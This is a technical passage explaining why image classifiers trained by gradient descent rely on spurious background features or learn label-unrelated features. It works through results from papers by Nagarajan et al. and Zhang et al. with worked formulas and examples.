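A model may also have to learn its features from source data that contains a shortcut. Photos of cows usually show grass and photos of camels usually show sand, so a classifier can use the background to tell them apart. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that a classifier trained by gradient descent can rely on the background even when the animal's shape determines the label perfectly.

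The analysis covers only tasks that should be easy. A linear function of the shape features predicts every label correctly, and these features have the same distribution in every domain. The background is a single feature that takes two values in training. It is independent of the shape features given the label, and it doesn't mix with them in the input.

The first cause is geometric. On separable data with logistic loss, gradient descent slowly approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Fitting more examples usually takes a longer vector. The classifier can save length by using the background for the majority of examples and the shape mainly for the minority, such as cows on sand. Let r be the length needed to fit only the minority by shape, divided by the length needed to fit everyone by shape.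 If the background takes the values 1 and −1, its weight lies between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

With r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. With r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, and such an example is still classified correctly.

The second cause is statistical and appears even when the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. Suppose shape and background each take the values 1 and −1, the shape always equals the label, and the background equals it in a share p of the examples. Write u and v for the weights on shape and background. Under exponential loss, gradient descent with infinitely small steps changes v at the rate

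e^(−u) · [p e^(−v) − (1 − p) e^v].

If p is above one half, the bracket is positive at v = 0, so training starts by adding weight to the background. It stops adding weight when v = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.15 if the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one.

The background weight v never returns to zero. Its influence relative to u declines only because u keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time. After 1,000 units of time, v is about 18% of u, and after a million it is still 9%. If the background signal became ten times stronger in the target, the model would misclassify every example with an unusual background until about time 174,000. Longer training helps, but far more slowly than in the noise-free regression.

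Nagarajan and colleagues prove that within these easy tasks, linear models don't rely on the background if both causes are absent. To test the statistical cause in neural networks, they duplicated majority examples until these outnumbered the minority ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier, but it made a fully connected network on digits and a residual network on CIFAR-10 more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. The effect therefore isn't confined to linear models, but the formulas don't give a rate for either network.

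### Learning features that don't predict the label

In the results so far, the background has helped predict the label in the source domain. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) finds that networks can also learn background features that are unrelated to the label.

In their model, each input is a sum of many perpendicular features. The core features point one way for label 1 and the opposite way for label −1. The background features are independent of the label, but their strengths are positive in the source and negative in the target. A classifier that uses only the core features makes no errors in either domain.

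The mechanism depends on the hidden units of a ReLU network, which output zero when their input is negative. Suppose a unit that supports label 1 is active on 80% of the examples with that label and 20% of the others. Suppose also that a background feature has average strength 0.5 in both classes. Early in training, the gradient pushes the unit's weight on this feature by an amount proportional to

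½ · (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.15.

A ReLU unit learns the background because it is active more often on one class than on the other. A linear unit responds to all examples, so the two classes' contributions to the gradient for the background cancel.

In the target, the background features change sign and can switch the unit off. If the core features contribute 0.4 to the unit's input in the source and the background features contribute 0.5, the unit outputs 0.9. In the target, the background features contribute −0.5, so the input is −0.1 and the output is 0, and the model loses the core information as well.

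Zhang and colleagues prove that a randomly initialized two-layer ReLU network trained by SGD can do well on the source domain and fail on the target domain. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, doesn't prevent this failure. Linear networks don't fail this way. Removing correlations between background and label from the training data would therefore not be enough to prevent the failure, although the proof relies on a specific shift that reverses the sign of the background.

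They also looked for a failure in deep networks that spurious correlations couldn't explain. They used pretrained models such as CLIP as teachers and trained new networks with the same architecture to reproduce the teachers' features on source images. A linear classifier did about as well on the source with the copied features as with the original ones. But on targets related to ImageNet, the new networks closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers, and they did even worse on wildlife photos and on a dataset of sketches, paintings and photographs.

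The team argues that any spurious correlations in the teacher's features should affect teacher and copy alike, so the gap must come from how the copy was trained. Feature contamination is one possible cause. Another is that matching the teacher on source images doesn't determine the copy's features on very different images, just as the source data didn't determine one of the weights in the two-weight example. The accuracy gap alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.
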